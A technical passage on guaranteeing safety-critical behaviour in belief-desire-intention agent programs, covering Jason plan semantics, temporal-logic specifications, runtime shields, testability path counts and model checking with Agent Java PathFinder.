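# Guaranteeing Safety-Critical Behaviour in Belief-Desire-Intention Agent Programs

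## How a belief-desire-intention agent is written and run

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a way of writing software agents, which are programs that sense their surroundings and act on them without a person directing each step. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals to achieve, and intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to. Its programmer writes a library of plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them as it runs. The psychological terms refer to ordinary data structures. A belief is an entry in a small database, and an intention is a stack of partly executed plans.

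*Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2023) gives an example of the work such an agent might do. A rover with a radiation sensor drives between waypoints in a nuclear facility and inspects barrels of waste for leaks. It has more than one route to the barrels, and the programmer wants to be sure that it never keeps driving through high radiation, whichever route it picks. This is the agent's critical behaviour, the part where an error could cause serious harm or loss.

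### From Bratman to Jason

The belief-desire-intention model began with the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of practical reasoning, which is reasoning that ends in action. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, summarise it as two steps. In deliberation, an agent weighs its conflicting desires and chooses a state of affairs to bring about. In means-ends reasoning, it works out how to do so, usually by adopting a recipe it already has. An intention, unlike a desire, involves commitment. Someone who intends to catch a train keeps trying to catch it and arranges other things around it, while someone who would merely like to catch it may do neither.

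In the same year, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which put a similar idea into software. Their reasons were more computational than philosophical. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* that working out a plan from first principles takes so much computation that it is doubtful whether a system under tight real-time limits can do it at all. PRS instead executes plans that people have written at design time. Unlike with an ordinary library of procedures, a program calls a plan by the effect it wants, without having to name it, and each plan carries a description of the situations it suits. Several plans can therefore serve the same end, and the system chooses between them at run time.

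Anand Rao simplified PRS into a small logic-based language in 1996 and named it AgentSpeak(L); most authors now drop the "(L)". It was an abstract language for studying such systems. In practice, people run Jason, which *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes as an AgentSpeak interpreter developed for Java. JaCaMo is a larger framework in which Jason runs the agents, a tool called CArtAgO models the environment they perceive and act on, and a third layer handles organisations of agents.

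### What a plan looks like

A plan has a triggering event, a context condition and a body. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of an agent that wants to get home and has three plans for doing so.

| Plan | Triggering event | Context condition | Body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (train) | new goal: go home | a train is imminent | walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch the train; walk home |
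| B (bicycle) | new goal: go home | it is not raining, and the agent has a bicycle | cycle home |
| C (bus) | new goal: go home | none (always true) | walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch the bus; walk home |

In AgentSpeak notation the bicycle plan comes out roughly like this:

```
+!go_home : not raining & have(bicycle) <- cycle_home.
```

The exclamation mark denotes a goal to achieve, and the plus sign means that the agent has just acquired it. A trigger can also be a lost goal (`-!`), a new belief (`+`) or a lost belief (`-`). The context condition sits between the colon and the arrow. The steps follow the arrow, and each is an action in the world, a change to the agent's own beliefs, a query to those beliefs, or a subgoal that needs its own plan. For example, "catch the train" could be a subgoal with one plan for an agent that has a ticket and another for an agent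 that has to buy one.

The meaning of `not` matters for safety. In the formal semantics that Vieira and colleagues give, `not raining` is true whenever "raining" does not follow from the agent's beliefs, so an agent with a broken rain sensor will pass the test in a downpour. A rover plan guarded by `not radiation(high)` has the same weakness, because the guard is also true when the sensor reports nothing. Jason lets a programmer store explicit negative beliefs, so a plan can require positive evidence that the radiation is not high, but the programmer has to remember to write that requirement. A belief revision function, separate from the interpreter proper, turns perceptions into beliefs, and the plans use whatever beliefs it produces.

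The code that posts the goal "go home" does not refer to trains, bicycles or buses, so a programmer can add a fourth plan, such as taking a taxi, without changing that code or the other three plans. Winikoff and Cranefield regard this as a key reason for the flexibility of BDI programming. A conventional program would list the options in order in an if-then-else statement that a reviewer could read. In a BDI program, each plan has its own condition, so the overall decision rule is spread across the plan library.

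### One event through the reasoning cycle

The interpreter runs a loop called the reasoning cycle, which has ten steps in Jason. Suppose the agent receives the goal of going home while it believes that a train is imminent, that it is raining and that it owns a bicycle.

Each cycle starts with messages from other agents. The interpreter then takes one event, here `+!go_home`, from the set of waiting events. Jason handles only one event per cycle, a restriction that *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) criticises as unnecessary on modern processors.

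Next the interpreter collects the *relevant* plans, those whose trigger matches the event. Writing *ps* for the plan library and *te* for the triggering event, Vieira and colleagues define the set as

RelPlans(ps, te) = { (p, θ) : p ∈ ps, and θ makes the trigger of p match te }

where θ is a substitution, an assignment of values to the variables in the plan. (A rover's plan for `+!inspect(WP)` matches the event `+!inspect(wp1)` once WP stands for wp1.) All three go-home plans are relevant.

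From these the interpreter keeps the *applicable* plans, those whose context condition follows from the current beliefs *bs*:

AppPlans(bs, R) = { (p, θ′∘θ) : (p, θ) ∈ R, and bs ⊨ Ctxt(p)θθ′ }

R is the set of relevant plans, Ctxt(p) is the context condition of plan p, and θ′ fills in any variables the trigger left open. The rain rules out the bicycle, leaving the train and the bus.

A selection function then picks one of the applicable plans. According to Ferrando and Cardoso, it usually takes the first one, so the order of the plans in the source file can determine which one runs. Programmers can replace this function, as well as the functions that pick the next event and the next intention to work on. Suppose the plan selection function picks the train.

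The chosen plan becomes part of an intention. If the goal came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If it was a subgoal of a plan already under way, the interpreter puts the new plan on top of that plan's stack, and the older plan waits until the subgoal is done. Most agents have several intentions at once, so the interpreter selects one and executes a single step from the plan on top. If the step is an action in the world, the intention pauses until the result comes back. At the end of the cycle, the interpreter removes any plan that has no steps left.

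After one full cycle, the agent has only set off for the station. Catching the train is still several cycles away, and in the meantime the interpreter may handle other events and advance other intentions.

Suppose the agent reaches the station and finds that the trains are delayed, so the second step of Plan A fails. In the generic cycle that Winikoff and Cranefield describe, the interpreter returns to the goal, checks again which of the untried plans apply, and tries one. It is still raining, so the agent heads for the bus. If there is a bus strike but the rain has stopped by then, the agent can still cycle, using a plan that was not available when it started. In Jason, as Bordini and Hübner define it in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, a failed action instead posts the event `-!go_home`, as does a goal for which no plan applies. If the programmer wrote a failure plan, it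 responds to that event. Otherwise the interpreter drops the whole intention, including any larger task that going home was part of. Each possible failure adds further paths through the program, which increases the number of possible runs.

### The context condition is tested once

The interpreter evaluates a plan's context condition only when it is choosing a plan, a limit that Ferrando and Cardoso stress. If it starts to rain when the agent is halfway home on its bicycle, Plan B's condition becomes false, but the agent continues with Plan B. Winikoff and Cranefield's train plan includes a step in its body that checks whether the service is on time, because the interpreter checked the condition "a train is imminent" only when it chose the plan.

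Subgoals mitigate this slightly, because the interpreter chooses a plan for each new subgoal by testing the candidates' context conditions against the agent's current beliefs. It does not recheck the context condition of the plan that posted the subgoal.

The event mechanism only partly closes the gap. A high radiation reading creates a new belief, and a new belief is an event, so the programmer can write a plan triggered by `+radiation(high)`. When the reading comes in, the interpreter will start a new intention from that plan. But the old intention, which drives the rover forward, stays in the set. The intention selection function determines which of the two runs first, and the drive continues unless some plan explicitly suspends or drops it. Jason has built-in actions for dropping intentions, but the programmer has to foresee the danger and call them in the right place.

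Ferrando and Cardoso can fairly claim that the developer has complete control over the agent, but only in the sense that a person wrote every plan. The agent's behaviour in a given hour depends on which beliefs arrived when, which plans applied then, and how the interpreter interleaved the results.

### Successful is not the same as correct

BDI interpreters track success and failure, but a successful run does not mean that the agent behaved well. Winikoff and Cranefield show this with a traffic controller that achieves its goal by setting every signal at an intersection to green. The interpreter treats this run as successful, even though it could cause fatal collisions.

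Correct behaviour can also mean failing to achieve a goal, as when the controller's goal is to route cars from one point to another and an accident has blocked the key bridge between them.

Jason's interpreter counts a goal as accomplished when the plan adopted for it has no steps left, so an agent whose plan for `go_home` ends in the wrong street still achieves `go_home` by this criterion. De Silva and colleagues classify Jason among the languages with procedural goals, "goals to do" something, as opposed to declarative goals "to be" in some state. Programmers can use coding patterns that test for the intended state, but even a perfect test would miss the traffic controller's fault, which lies in what it did on the way to that state. Judging a run incorrect requires a specification, a statement of what the agent may and may not do, and neither the plans nor the interpreter supplies one.

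### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

Such specifications are usually about traces. A trace is the sequence of events and actions in one run, and it may be infinite. A property divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, as in "the rover never drives on after a high radiation reading". A trace that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the rover eventually reports on every barrel". No finite trace can violate a liveness property, because the rover might still report later. Specifications generally need both kinds, since a rover that never moves would satisfy the safety property above without inspecting any barrels. Adding a deadline to a liveness property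 makes it a safety property. For example, "the rover reports within ten minutes" is violated once ten minutes pass without a report.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation for properties of this kind. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and four of them are enough here.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always, G p | p holds now and at every later point | G low: the radiation reading is low throughout |
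| eventually, F p | p holds now or at some later point | F reported: the rover reports at some point |
| next, X p | p holds at the very next point | G (high → X retreat): after any high reading, the next step is a retreat |
| until, p U q | q holds at some point, and p holds at every point before it | low U inspected: the reading stays low up to the inspection, which does take place |

"Until" includes the promise that q will come, so an until formula normally has a liveness part as well as a safety part.

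Ferrando and Cardoso use "always" for the rover's main requirement, that the perceived radiation level is always low. They use "until" to check the rover's instruments against each other: radiation stays low until the inspection finds the barrel sound, or it stays high until the inspection finds a leak. A context condition could not express either requirement. It can refer only to beliefs, and only at one moment, whereas these formulas cover the whole run of a plan and can mention actions and their order. (The word "perceived" deserves some attention. A formula about readings does not protect a rover whose sensor is wrong.)

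Goals can be written in the same notation. De Silva and colleagues point out that an achievement goal can be read as an "eventually" formula and a maintenance goal, such as keeping the battery charged, as an "always" formula. However, expressing a safety requirement as such a goal does not guarantee that the agent will meet it. Most agent programming languages do not support temporal goals in general. A maintenance goal only leads the agent to adopt a plan when the goal's condition fails or is about to fail, and that plan may also fail.

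Checking a running program's trace against a formal property is called runtime verification, and the component that does the checking is a monitor. Ferrando and Cardoso (2022) note in *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* that a monitor of a safety property can give only negative or inconclusive verdicts. For example, a monitor of G low can report "violated" after one high reading, since nothing that follows can make that reading low. After a thousand low readings it can report only "not yet violated", because the next one may be high. To report "satisfied" it would need to have seen the whole infinite trace. Safety properties with a fixed horizon are an exception. A monitor of X low reaches a verdict, positive or negative, after one step. A monitor of F reported can confirm success but never failure.

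A log with no violations is evidence about past runs, but it doesn't prove that the next run will be safe. If the monitor only observes, it reports a violation only after the rover has entered the radiation. Safety shields are monitors designed to avoid this delay by checking a plan's steps before the agent takes them. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso have since extended shields to respond to changes that other agents cause.

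A plan library and an interpreter do not by themselves ensure that the critical part of an agent's behaviour stays within bounds. A shield is one way to ensure this. The programmer could instead write checks into every plan by hand, prove before deployment that no run of the program exceeds those bounds, or leave the dangerous decisions to a component outside the agent. These approaches differ in the resources they require and in how much they rely on the person writing the plans.

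## How flexible plan choice multiplies possible behaviours

Developers usually test a program by running it on chosen cases and comparing each trace with the specification. Testing gives good evidence when the cases cover most of what the program can do. By Winikoff and Cranefield's formulas, a BDI agent with only 62 actions in its plans can have more than 24 trillion different runs. Most of these runs exist because the agent tries another plan when one fails, which also makes it reliable.

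### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows everything an agent might do to achieve one goal. The goal is at the top, with a branch for each plan that could achieve it. Each plan has a branch for each subgoal it posts, and each subgoal branches into its own plans, down to plans that contain only actions. The agent needs only one of a goal's plans to work, but a plan works only if all of its steps do. Computer scientists call this kind of structure an and-or tree.

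To get exact counts, Winikoff and Cranefield analysed uniform trees, in which every goal has the same number of plans and every plan above the bottom layer has the same number of subgoals. Four numbers describe such a tree:

- *j* is the number of applicable plans for each goal.
- *k* is the number of subgoals in each plan.
- *d* is the depth, meaning the number of layers of goals.
- *ℓ* is the number of actions before, between and after the subgoals of a plan. A plan with no subgoals has ℓ actions.

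With k = 2 and ℓ = 1, for example, a plan consists of an action, a subgoal, an action, a subgoal and a final action.

A path is one way of getting through the tree: a sequence of actions, each marked as having worked or failed. It is a successful path if the agent achieves the top goal and a failed path if it runs out of options. (As with the traffic controller that turned every signal green, a successful path can still be an unsafe one.)

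### Counting paths when a failure is final

Suppose first that the agent gets only one try at each goal, so a goal fails whenever its plan fails. Let Sg(d) and Fg(d) be the numbers of successful and failed paths of a goal at depth d, and let Sp(d) and Fp(d) be the same numbers for a plan. Plans at depth 0 have no subgoals.

The successes are easy to count. The agent picks one of j plans for a goal, so the possibilities add up. It has to achieve all k subgoals of a plan, so there they multiply:

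```
Sg(d) = j · Sp(d−1)
Sp(0) = 1
Sp(d) = Sg(d)^k
```

For k greater than 1, this gives Sg(d) = j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)). With j = k = 2 and depth 3, the exponent is 7, so there are 2⁷ = 128 successful paths.

A plan fails at the first step that fails, and everything before that step has worked. Take a plan with an action, a subgoal and another action. The first action can fail in one way. If it works, the subgoal can fail in Fg ways. If the subgoal works, which it can do in Sg ways, the last action can fail after each of them. That makes 1 + Fg + Sg failed paths. The general version is:

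```
Fg(d) = j · Fp(d−1)
Fp(0) = ℓ
Fp(d) = ℓ + (Fg(d) + ℓ·Sg(d)) · (1 + Sg(d) + … + Sg(d)^(k−1))
```

The last bracket is needed because a later subgoal can fail after any successful combination of the earlier ones. With j = k = 2, ℓ = 1 and depth 3, there are 614 failed paths. A tester could run all 742 paths, successful and failed, in an afternoon.

### Counting paths when the agent tries again

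Now suppose that the agent moves on to another applicable plan when one fails, as it does on most BDI platforms. (In Jason the programmer has to ask for this, using a standard coding pattern.) The formulas for plans stay the same, because the retrying happens at goals. For a goal to fail, all j plans must now fail, and the agent may have tried them in any of j! orders:

```
Fg(d) = j! · Fp(d−1)^j
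```

A goal succeeds if some plan works after i − 1 others have failed, where i runs from 1 to j:

```
Sg(d) = Σ  j!/(j−i)! · Fp(d−1)^(i−1) · Sp(d−1)
```

With j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1 again, a tree of depth 1 is one goal with two single-action plans. For example, a rover might be able to reach a barrel by the corridor or by the ramp. It can succeed in four ways: by the corridor, by the ramp, by the ramp after the corridor has failed, or by the corridor after the ramp has failed. It can fail in two ways, since it may try the two routes in either order.

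At depth 2, each of the top goal's plans contains two subgoals like that one, so each plan has 4 × 4 = 16 successful paths and 1 + (2 + 4)(1 + 4) = 31 failed paths. The top goal therefore has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful paths and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failed paths. At depth 3, each of the top goal's plans has 1,048,576 successful paths and 3,019,651 failed paths, and the same two formulas for the top goal give the totals in the last row.

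| Depth | Actions in the tree | Succeed, no second try | Fail, no second try | Succeed, with retrying | Fail, with retrying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 62 | 128 | 614 | about 6.33 trillion | about 18.2 trillion |

Without retrying, a failed plan ends the path. With retrying, each way in which the first plan can fail becomes the opening of many longer paths, one for every way the second plan can then go. Winikoff and Cranefield also give a formula for adding one more plan to a goal that already has j. If each plan can fail in a ways and succeed in b ways, then

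```
Sg with j+1 plans = (j+1) · (b + a · (Sg with j plans))
```

At the top of the depth-3 tree, where a is about 3 million, a goal with a single plan has about a million successful paths. A second plan multiplies that by about 6 million, and a third would multiply the result by about 9 million. A taxi plan is easy to add to the go-home agent, but the tester then has to consider taking a taxi after every way the train, bicycle or bus plan could have failed.

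An agent that retries plans without remembering which ones it has tried has infinitely many possible paths, because it can keep returning to the same blocked corridor forever.

To check that the model matched real software, Winikoff and Cranefield built two small trees in JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and ran both through every possible choice and failure. JACK produced 6 traces for one tree and 162 for the other, exactly the sets they had predicted.

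### More ways to fail, less chance of failing

Retrying raised the number of failed paths in the depth-3 tree from 614 to 18.2 trillion. It also makes the agent much less likely to fail. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the probability that the top goal fails in trees with j = k = 3 and ℓ = 1:

| Chance that an action fails | Depth | Goal fails, no second try | Goal fails, with retrying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
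| 5% | 2 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 5% | 3 | 72% | 0.81% |
| 5% | 4 | 98% | 0.86% |
| 1% | 2 | 7% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 3 | 22% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 4 | 55% | 0.006% |

At depth 4, an agent that cannot retry must complete 79 actions in a row without a failure. If each action succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all 79 succeed is 0.95⁷⁹, or less than 2%. Retrying repairs most failures lower in the tree. A plan just below the top goal then fails about 20% of the time, mainly because one of its own four actions fails. The chance that all three plans fail is about 0.2³, or 0.8%, and extra depth barely changes it.

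The two results are compatible because a path count gives every path the same weight, however unlikely it is. In the tree with 24 trillion paths, about three quarters end in failure. But if actions fail 5% of the time, the agent follows one of those paths in only about 3% of runs, according to the same probability formulas. Most of the failed paths are unlikely because they are long sequences of failed actions.

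This makes testing difficult, because ordinary test runs will seldom reach the failed paths, and there are far too many of these paths to set up one by one.

The low failure rates also depend on the agent always having an applicable plan left to try, and on actions failing independently. Winikoff and Cranefield relaxed the first assumption by giving each goal a fixed chance of having no applicable plan whenever the agent needs one. At depth 4, with a 5% action failure rate, a 1% chance of having no applicable plan raises the overall failure rate from 0.86% to 2.8%, and a 5% chance raises it to 16.5%. The second assumption doesn't hold when one fault affects several plans. A rover with a jammed wheel will fail at every plan that involves driving, so having three such plans may be no better than having one.

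### Do the numbers survive more realistic assumptions?

Many paths remain even when failures are rare. Winikoff and Cranefield considered the tree with j = k = d = 3, which has about 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ paths. Most of these contain unrealistically many failures, but about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths remain when at most one action in ten fails.

The factor j! is also open to challenge, since it assumes that the agent may try its plans in any order, whereas Jason usually takes the first applicable one. If every plan were always applicable, the order would never vary, and the same formulas without the orderings would give about 55 million paths for the depth-3 tree instead of 24 trillion. That is still a lot of tests for 62 actions. In practice the order does vary, because different plans are applicable at different moments.

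Real trees are not uniform either. Winikoff and Cranefield used a published tree from an industrial program at the carmaker Daimler, which had used BDI agents to run business processes. The tree has 57 goals. Without retrying, it has 294,912 successful paths. With retrying and one action in each plan, it has about 970 billion successful paths and 630 billion failed ones. With four actions in each plan, the successful paths alone number about 3 × 10²⁰. These figures are probably too low, because the tree offers a choice of plans only at the bottom and the count leaves out decisions made within the real plans.

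The Daimler developers found testing hard. Burmeister and colleagues, who described the project in 2008, specified ten test scenarios and struggled to write context conditions that gave the right behaviour in all ten. The program had about 100 variables that context conditions could refer to, and changing one of them could switch goals on or off across a large part of the process. One application can't show what BDI programs are generally like. Winikoff and Cranefield say they would have liked more applications, but few published projects give enough detail.

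Some of their assumptions keep the count down. For instance, they rule out loops, although BDI programmers often write a loop by having a plan post its own goal again. In a separate calculation, they took a minimal looping program with one goal and two plans. One plan performs an action and posts the goal again, and the other performs a single action and stops. With paths limited to 62 actions, this program still has about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths, more than the whole 62-action tree.

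They also assume that the agent pursues a plan's subgoals one after another. If it pursues two at once, it can interleave their steps. Two sequences of l steps each can be interleaved in (2l)!/(l!·l!) ways, which is 252 when l is 5 and 184,756 when l is 10.

### Are BDI programs worse than ordinary ones?

Running every path is hard for any program, so these numbers need a baseline. Winikoff and Cranefield used ordinary procedural programs made only of statements, sequences and if-then-else choices. They compared programs of equal size, counting statements in the procedural programs and actions in the agent programs.

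A procedural program of m statements has the most paths when it is a sequence of three-way choices, which gives 3^(m/3) paths if m is a multiple of 3 and slightly fewer otherwise. For 62 statements the maximum is about 7 billion, compared with 24 trillion for the BDI tree. For 363 statements it is about 5 × 10⁵⁷, compared with 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷. Typical procedural programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. The 8,448 possible programs with seven statements average 4.4 paths, and the maximum is 12.

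If the BDI agent cannot try another plan after one fails, the 62-action tree has 742 paths, far fewer than the 7 billion that a procedural program of the same size can have. So BDI programs are unusually hard to cover because they combine a choice of plans with retrying, not because of the choice alone.

BDI agents can recover from failures, so comparing them with procedural programs that cannot might seem unfair. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, therefore gave the procedural programs exception handlers, which are blocks of code that run when a statement fails. BDI programs still had more paths, even when he allowed an unrealistic number of nested handlers.

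### A weaker standard: every branch instead of every path

Few testers try to run every path, and a more common target is branch coverage, also called the all-edges criterion. This criterion represents the program as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that might come next. The tests are adequate if, together, they follow every arrow at least once. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) works out how many tests a BDI program needs to meet this criterion.

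The number is much smaller because one run can test several parts of the program. For any part P, let y(P) be the number of tests in which it succeeds, n(P) the number in which it fails, and p(P) the total. A single action needs two tests, one of each kind. For P₁ followed by P₂, the rule is

```
p(P₁; P₂) = n(P₁) + max(y(P₁), p(P₂))
```

Every test in which P₁ succeeds carries on into P₂, so it counts towards covering both parts. When counting paths, one multiplies the successes of P₁ by the possibilities for P₂. Here one only takes the larger of two numbers. A similar rule covers a backup plan P₂ that runs when P₁ fails:

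```
p(P₁, else P₂) = y(P₁) + max(n(P₁), p(P₂))
```

For the tree with j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1, these rules give 6 tests for 6 paths at depth 1, 22 tests for 2,946 paths at depth 2, and 78 tests for 24 trillion paths at depth 3.

Those figures assume that all of a goal's plans are applicable. A longer version of the analysis, in the workshop volume *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (Baldoni, Müller and colleagues, 2016), also covers the case where context conditions may rule plans out, so that a goal can fail with plans still untried. Allowing for this roughly doubles the number of tests, to 141 for the depth-3 tree. The next table uses these higher figures. Its last column shows the most tests that a procedural program of the same size can need if 1% of its statements are exception handlers, a share Winikoff took from surveys of real code.

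| Actions or statements | j, k, d | BDI: all paths | BDI: all edges | Procedural: all edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 2, 3, 4 | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 3, 4, 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

A team could run 10,777 automated tests without much difficulty. By this standard, the BDI program is harder to test in three of the four cases. If all plans are applicable, it needs only 78, 2,961, 808 and 4,767 tests, and is harder to test in two of the cases. The number of plans per goal matters most. Both trees with three plans per goal are harder to test whether or not all plans are applicable.

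Switching off retrying does little to reduce the number of tests that branch coverage needs for trees with two plans per goal. With three plans per goal, though, it cuts the number for the 363-action tree from 6,391 to 469. Winikoff concludes that switching off retrying doesn't significantly reduce the number of tests, but the three-plan reduction is small only compared with retrying's effect on the number of paths.

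### What branch coverage misses

Branch coverage takes little account of how the agent reached a step, which often matters when the agent acts in the world. A rover that begins an inspection after two failed attempts has less battery charge, may be in a different place, and may have left a door open.

Suppose a plan has two subgoals, to reach the barrel and then to scan it. The rover can get there by a short route or a long one, and it can scan with a camera or with a probe on its arm. Each subgoal has 4 successful paths and 2 failed ones, so the plan has 4 × 4 = 16 successful paths and 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 failed ones. By Winikoff's rule, 8 tests cover every branch of these 26 paths. Suppose also that the short route passes a strong radiation source that fogs the camera, so that a leaking barrel looks sound. The 8 tests can cover every branch without ever including the short route followed directly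 by the camera, because they can include the short route followed by the probe and the long route followed by the camera.

Testers of ordinary software regard branch coverage as the minimum, but Winikoff thinks it may suit agents less well because their behaviour depends on their history. He treats the two standards as bounds, with all paths too pessimistic and all edges too optimistic. In the version that Baldoni and colleagues published, he concludes that the feasibility of testing a whole BDI program "remains unsettled".

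### What neither count includes

Both analyses cover an agent with one goal, so they leave out switching between intentions. A failure-free run of the 62-action tree takes 13 actions. An agent pursuing two such goals at once can interleave two of these runs in 10,400,600 ways. Many of these interleavings will make no practical difference, and an interpreter with a fixed rule for taking turns excludes most of them. But the rule doesn't control when a new belief arrives or how long an action takes. Winikoff and Cranefield suggest looking for equivalent interleavings as future work.

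Context conditions can also multiply the options. In Jason they can contain variables and draw on rules like those of Prolog, a logic programming language. Consider this plan:

```
+!inspect_next : barrel(B) & not checked(B) <- scan(B).
```

The programmer has written one plan, but the interpreter finds an applicable instance of it for each unchecked barrel, so counting the plans in the source file doesn't give j. With ten barrels, j is 10. If the agent retries and every scan fails, it can go through the barrels in 10!, or about 3.6 million, different orders. With Prolog-like rules, a condition can have infinitely many solutions, a case that Winikoff and Cranefield exclude.

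Both analyses treat an action as a single step that either works or fails, but an action may itself be complicated. In JACK, the body of a plan can contain any Java code, including loops and conditionals, and Jason programs can also call Java code. One action in the tree might be a thousand-line route-finding routine with its own bugs.

Finally, a path records which steps the agent took but not the values it used. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a program that only squares a number, which has one path that a single test covers, despite having infinitely many possible inputs. For a rover, `drive(V)` is the same step at any speed, and a plan that starts when the radiation exceeds a threshold follows the same path whether that threshold is correct or a thousand times too high.

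### How many of the paths are dangerous?

The formulas count successes and failures but don't measure safety. A program with trillions of paths may have no dangerous ones. For example, if driving is the only hazardous thing a rover can do, and every plan makes it check for radiation immediately before driving, the number of ways it can come to drive may not matter much.

On the other hand, a single mistake can appear in a large share of the paths. The 162-path tree that Winikoff and Cranefield ran on JACK has two plans for its top goal. Each consists of an action, a subgoal and another action, and each subgoal has two single-action plans. Suppose one of the top plans is to enter a room, take a radiation reading and drive on. The rover takes the reading with its main or backup sensor, and tries the other if the first fails. Suppose also that whatever breaks the main sensor makes the backup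 read too low. The dangerous sequence is then that the main sensor fails, the backup gives a reading and the rover drives on. This sequence occurs in 26 of the 162 paths, because the other top plan may have failed beforehand in any of 7 ways, or may run afterwards in any of 11 ways if the drive breaks down.

Those 26 paths make up 16% of the total, but they occur in far fewer than 16% of runs. If each action fails 5% of the time and the rover is equally likely to choose any of its plans, the dangerous sequence occurs in about 1.2% of runs, or one in 80. A few hundred realistic test runs would very probably expose it.

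Estimating how often an agent misbehaves doesn't require covering all its paths, which somewhat weakens the argument from path counts. Winikoff and Cranefield correctly point out that tens of thousands of tests cover only a tiny fraction of 10¹³ paths. But if test runs are drawn at random from the conditions the agent will meet in service, about 3,000 runs without a violation give 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below one in a thousand, however many paths there are.

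A failure rate of one in a thousand is rarely good enough for critical behaviour. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, and a new plan or a different building means starting again. The test conditions also have to match the real ones, including rare combinations of faults that nobody thought of. Winikoff and Cranefield consider making the program easier to test by keeping its tree shallow or switching off retries, but either change gives up flexibility or robustness, which are the reasons for using a BDI agent. They see more promise in model checking, which can handle many cases together instead of running them one at a time.

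## Proving properties of an agent program before it runs

Model checking automatically searches every state a program can reach for violations of a stated property. It can handle programs with too many runs to test individually because many runs pass through the same states. When a run reaches a state the checker has already explored, the checker abandons that run and goes back to a choice it has not yet followed. The rover with ten unchecked barrels can try them in millions of orders, but if its next move depends only on which barrels it has already tried, the checker has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations to examine.

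If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds in every run that the search covered. The value of this result depends on the search's inputs, above all on how they represent the agent's environment.

### How the checker runs an agent

Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their collaborators built a model checker for BDI programs, and *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes it in detail. The checker builds on Java PathFinder, an open-source model checker for Java programs. Java PathFinder is a virtual machine (the software that executes Java code) that can save a program's state, return to it later and take a different branch.

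On top of this sits the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes for beliefs, plans, intentions and the stages of a reasoning cycle. A developer can use these classes to build an interpreter for a particular BDI language. The group's own language is Gwendolen, whose plans have a trigger, a condition and a body, much like Jason's. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) connects the interpreter to the model checker and adds a language for stating properties. This language combines the temporal operators of LTL with five operators about agents:

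| Operator | True when |
| --- | --- |
| B(f) | the agent believes f |
| Goal(f) | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I(f) | f is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has chosen a plan for it |
| A(f) | the last action to change the environment was f, and this agent took it |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment in which the agent is running |

AJPF executes the agent program in its interpreter, so nobody has to build a separate model of the program by hand. The result applies to the deployed agent as long as it uses the same interpreter.

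A cruise-control agent from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, is small enough to follow through the whole process. The agent tries to drive at the speed limit. In simplified notation, one rule and three of its plans are:

```
can_accelerate :- safe & not driver_accelerates & not driver_brakes.

+!at_speed_limit    : can_accelerate           <- accelerate; wait.
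-safe               : not driver_brakes        <- brake.
+driver_accelerates : safe & not driver_brakes <- accelerate.
```

The belief `safe` means that the car is a safe distance behind the one in front. The property to check is that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes this distance to be safe:

```
G (A(accelerate) → B(safe))
```

The checker also needs a source of perceptions. In this design, a separate component called an abstraction engine turns continuous sensor data into yes-or-no beliefs, so the researchers could read its code and list every belief it might send. These are `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. They then replaced the car and the road with a few lines of Java that choose a random set of these beliefs each time the agent acts. AJPF follows every possible outcome of a random choice, so here it follows up to 16 sets of beliefs after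 each action.

Some of those sets make little physical sense, such as one in which the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues kept these cases, partly because a faulty sensor could report them.

To search for violations, AJPF converts the negation of the property into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the runs in which the property fails. It advances the automaton alongside the agent and, if the automaton accepts a run, returns that run as a counterexample. If the programmer had left `safe` out of the last plan's condition, the counterexample would show the agent perceiving `driver_accelerates` without `safe`, choosing the last plan and accelerating. With `safe` included, AJPF found no violation.

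Two simplifications make the search manageable. First, perceptions change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time, so the search does not cover a warning that arrives while the agent is deliberating. Second, AJPF usually checks the property only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it can miss a belief that appears and disappears within one cycle.

### A satellite that had already been through testing

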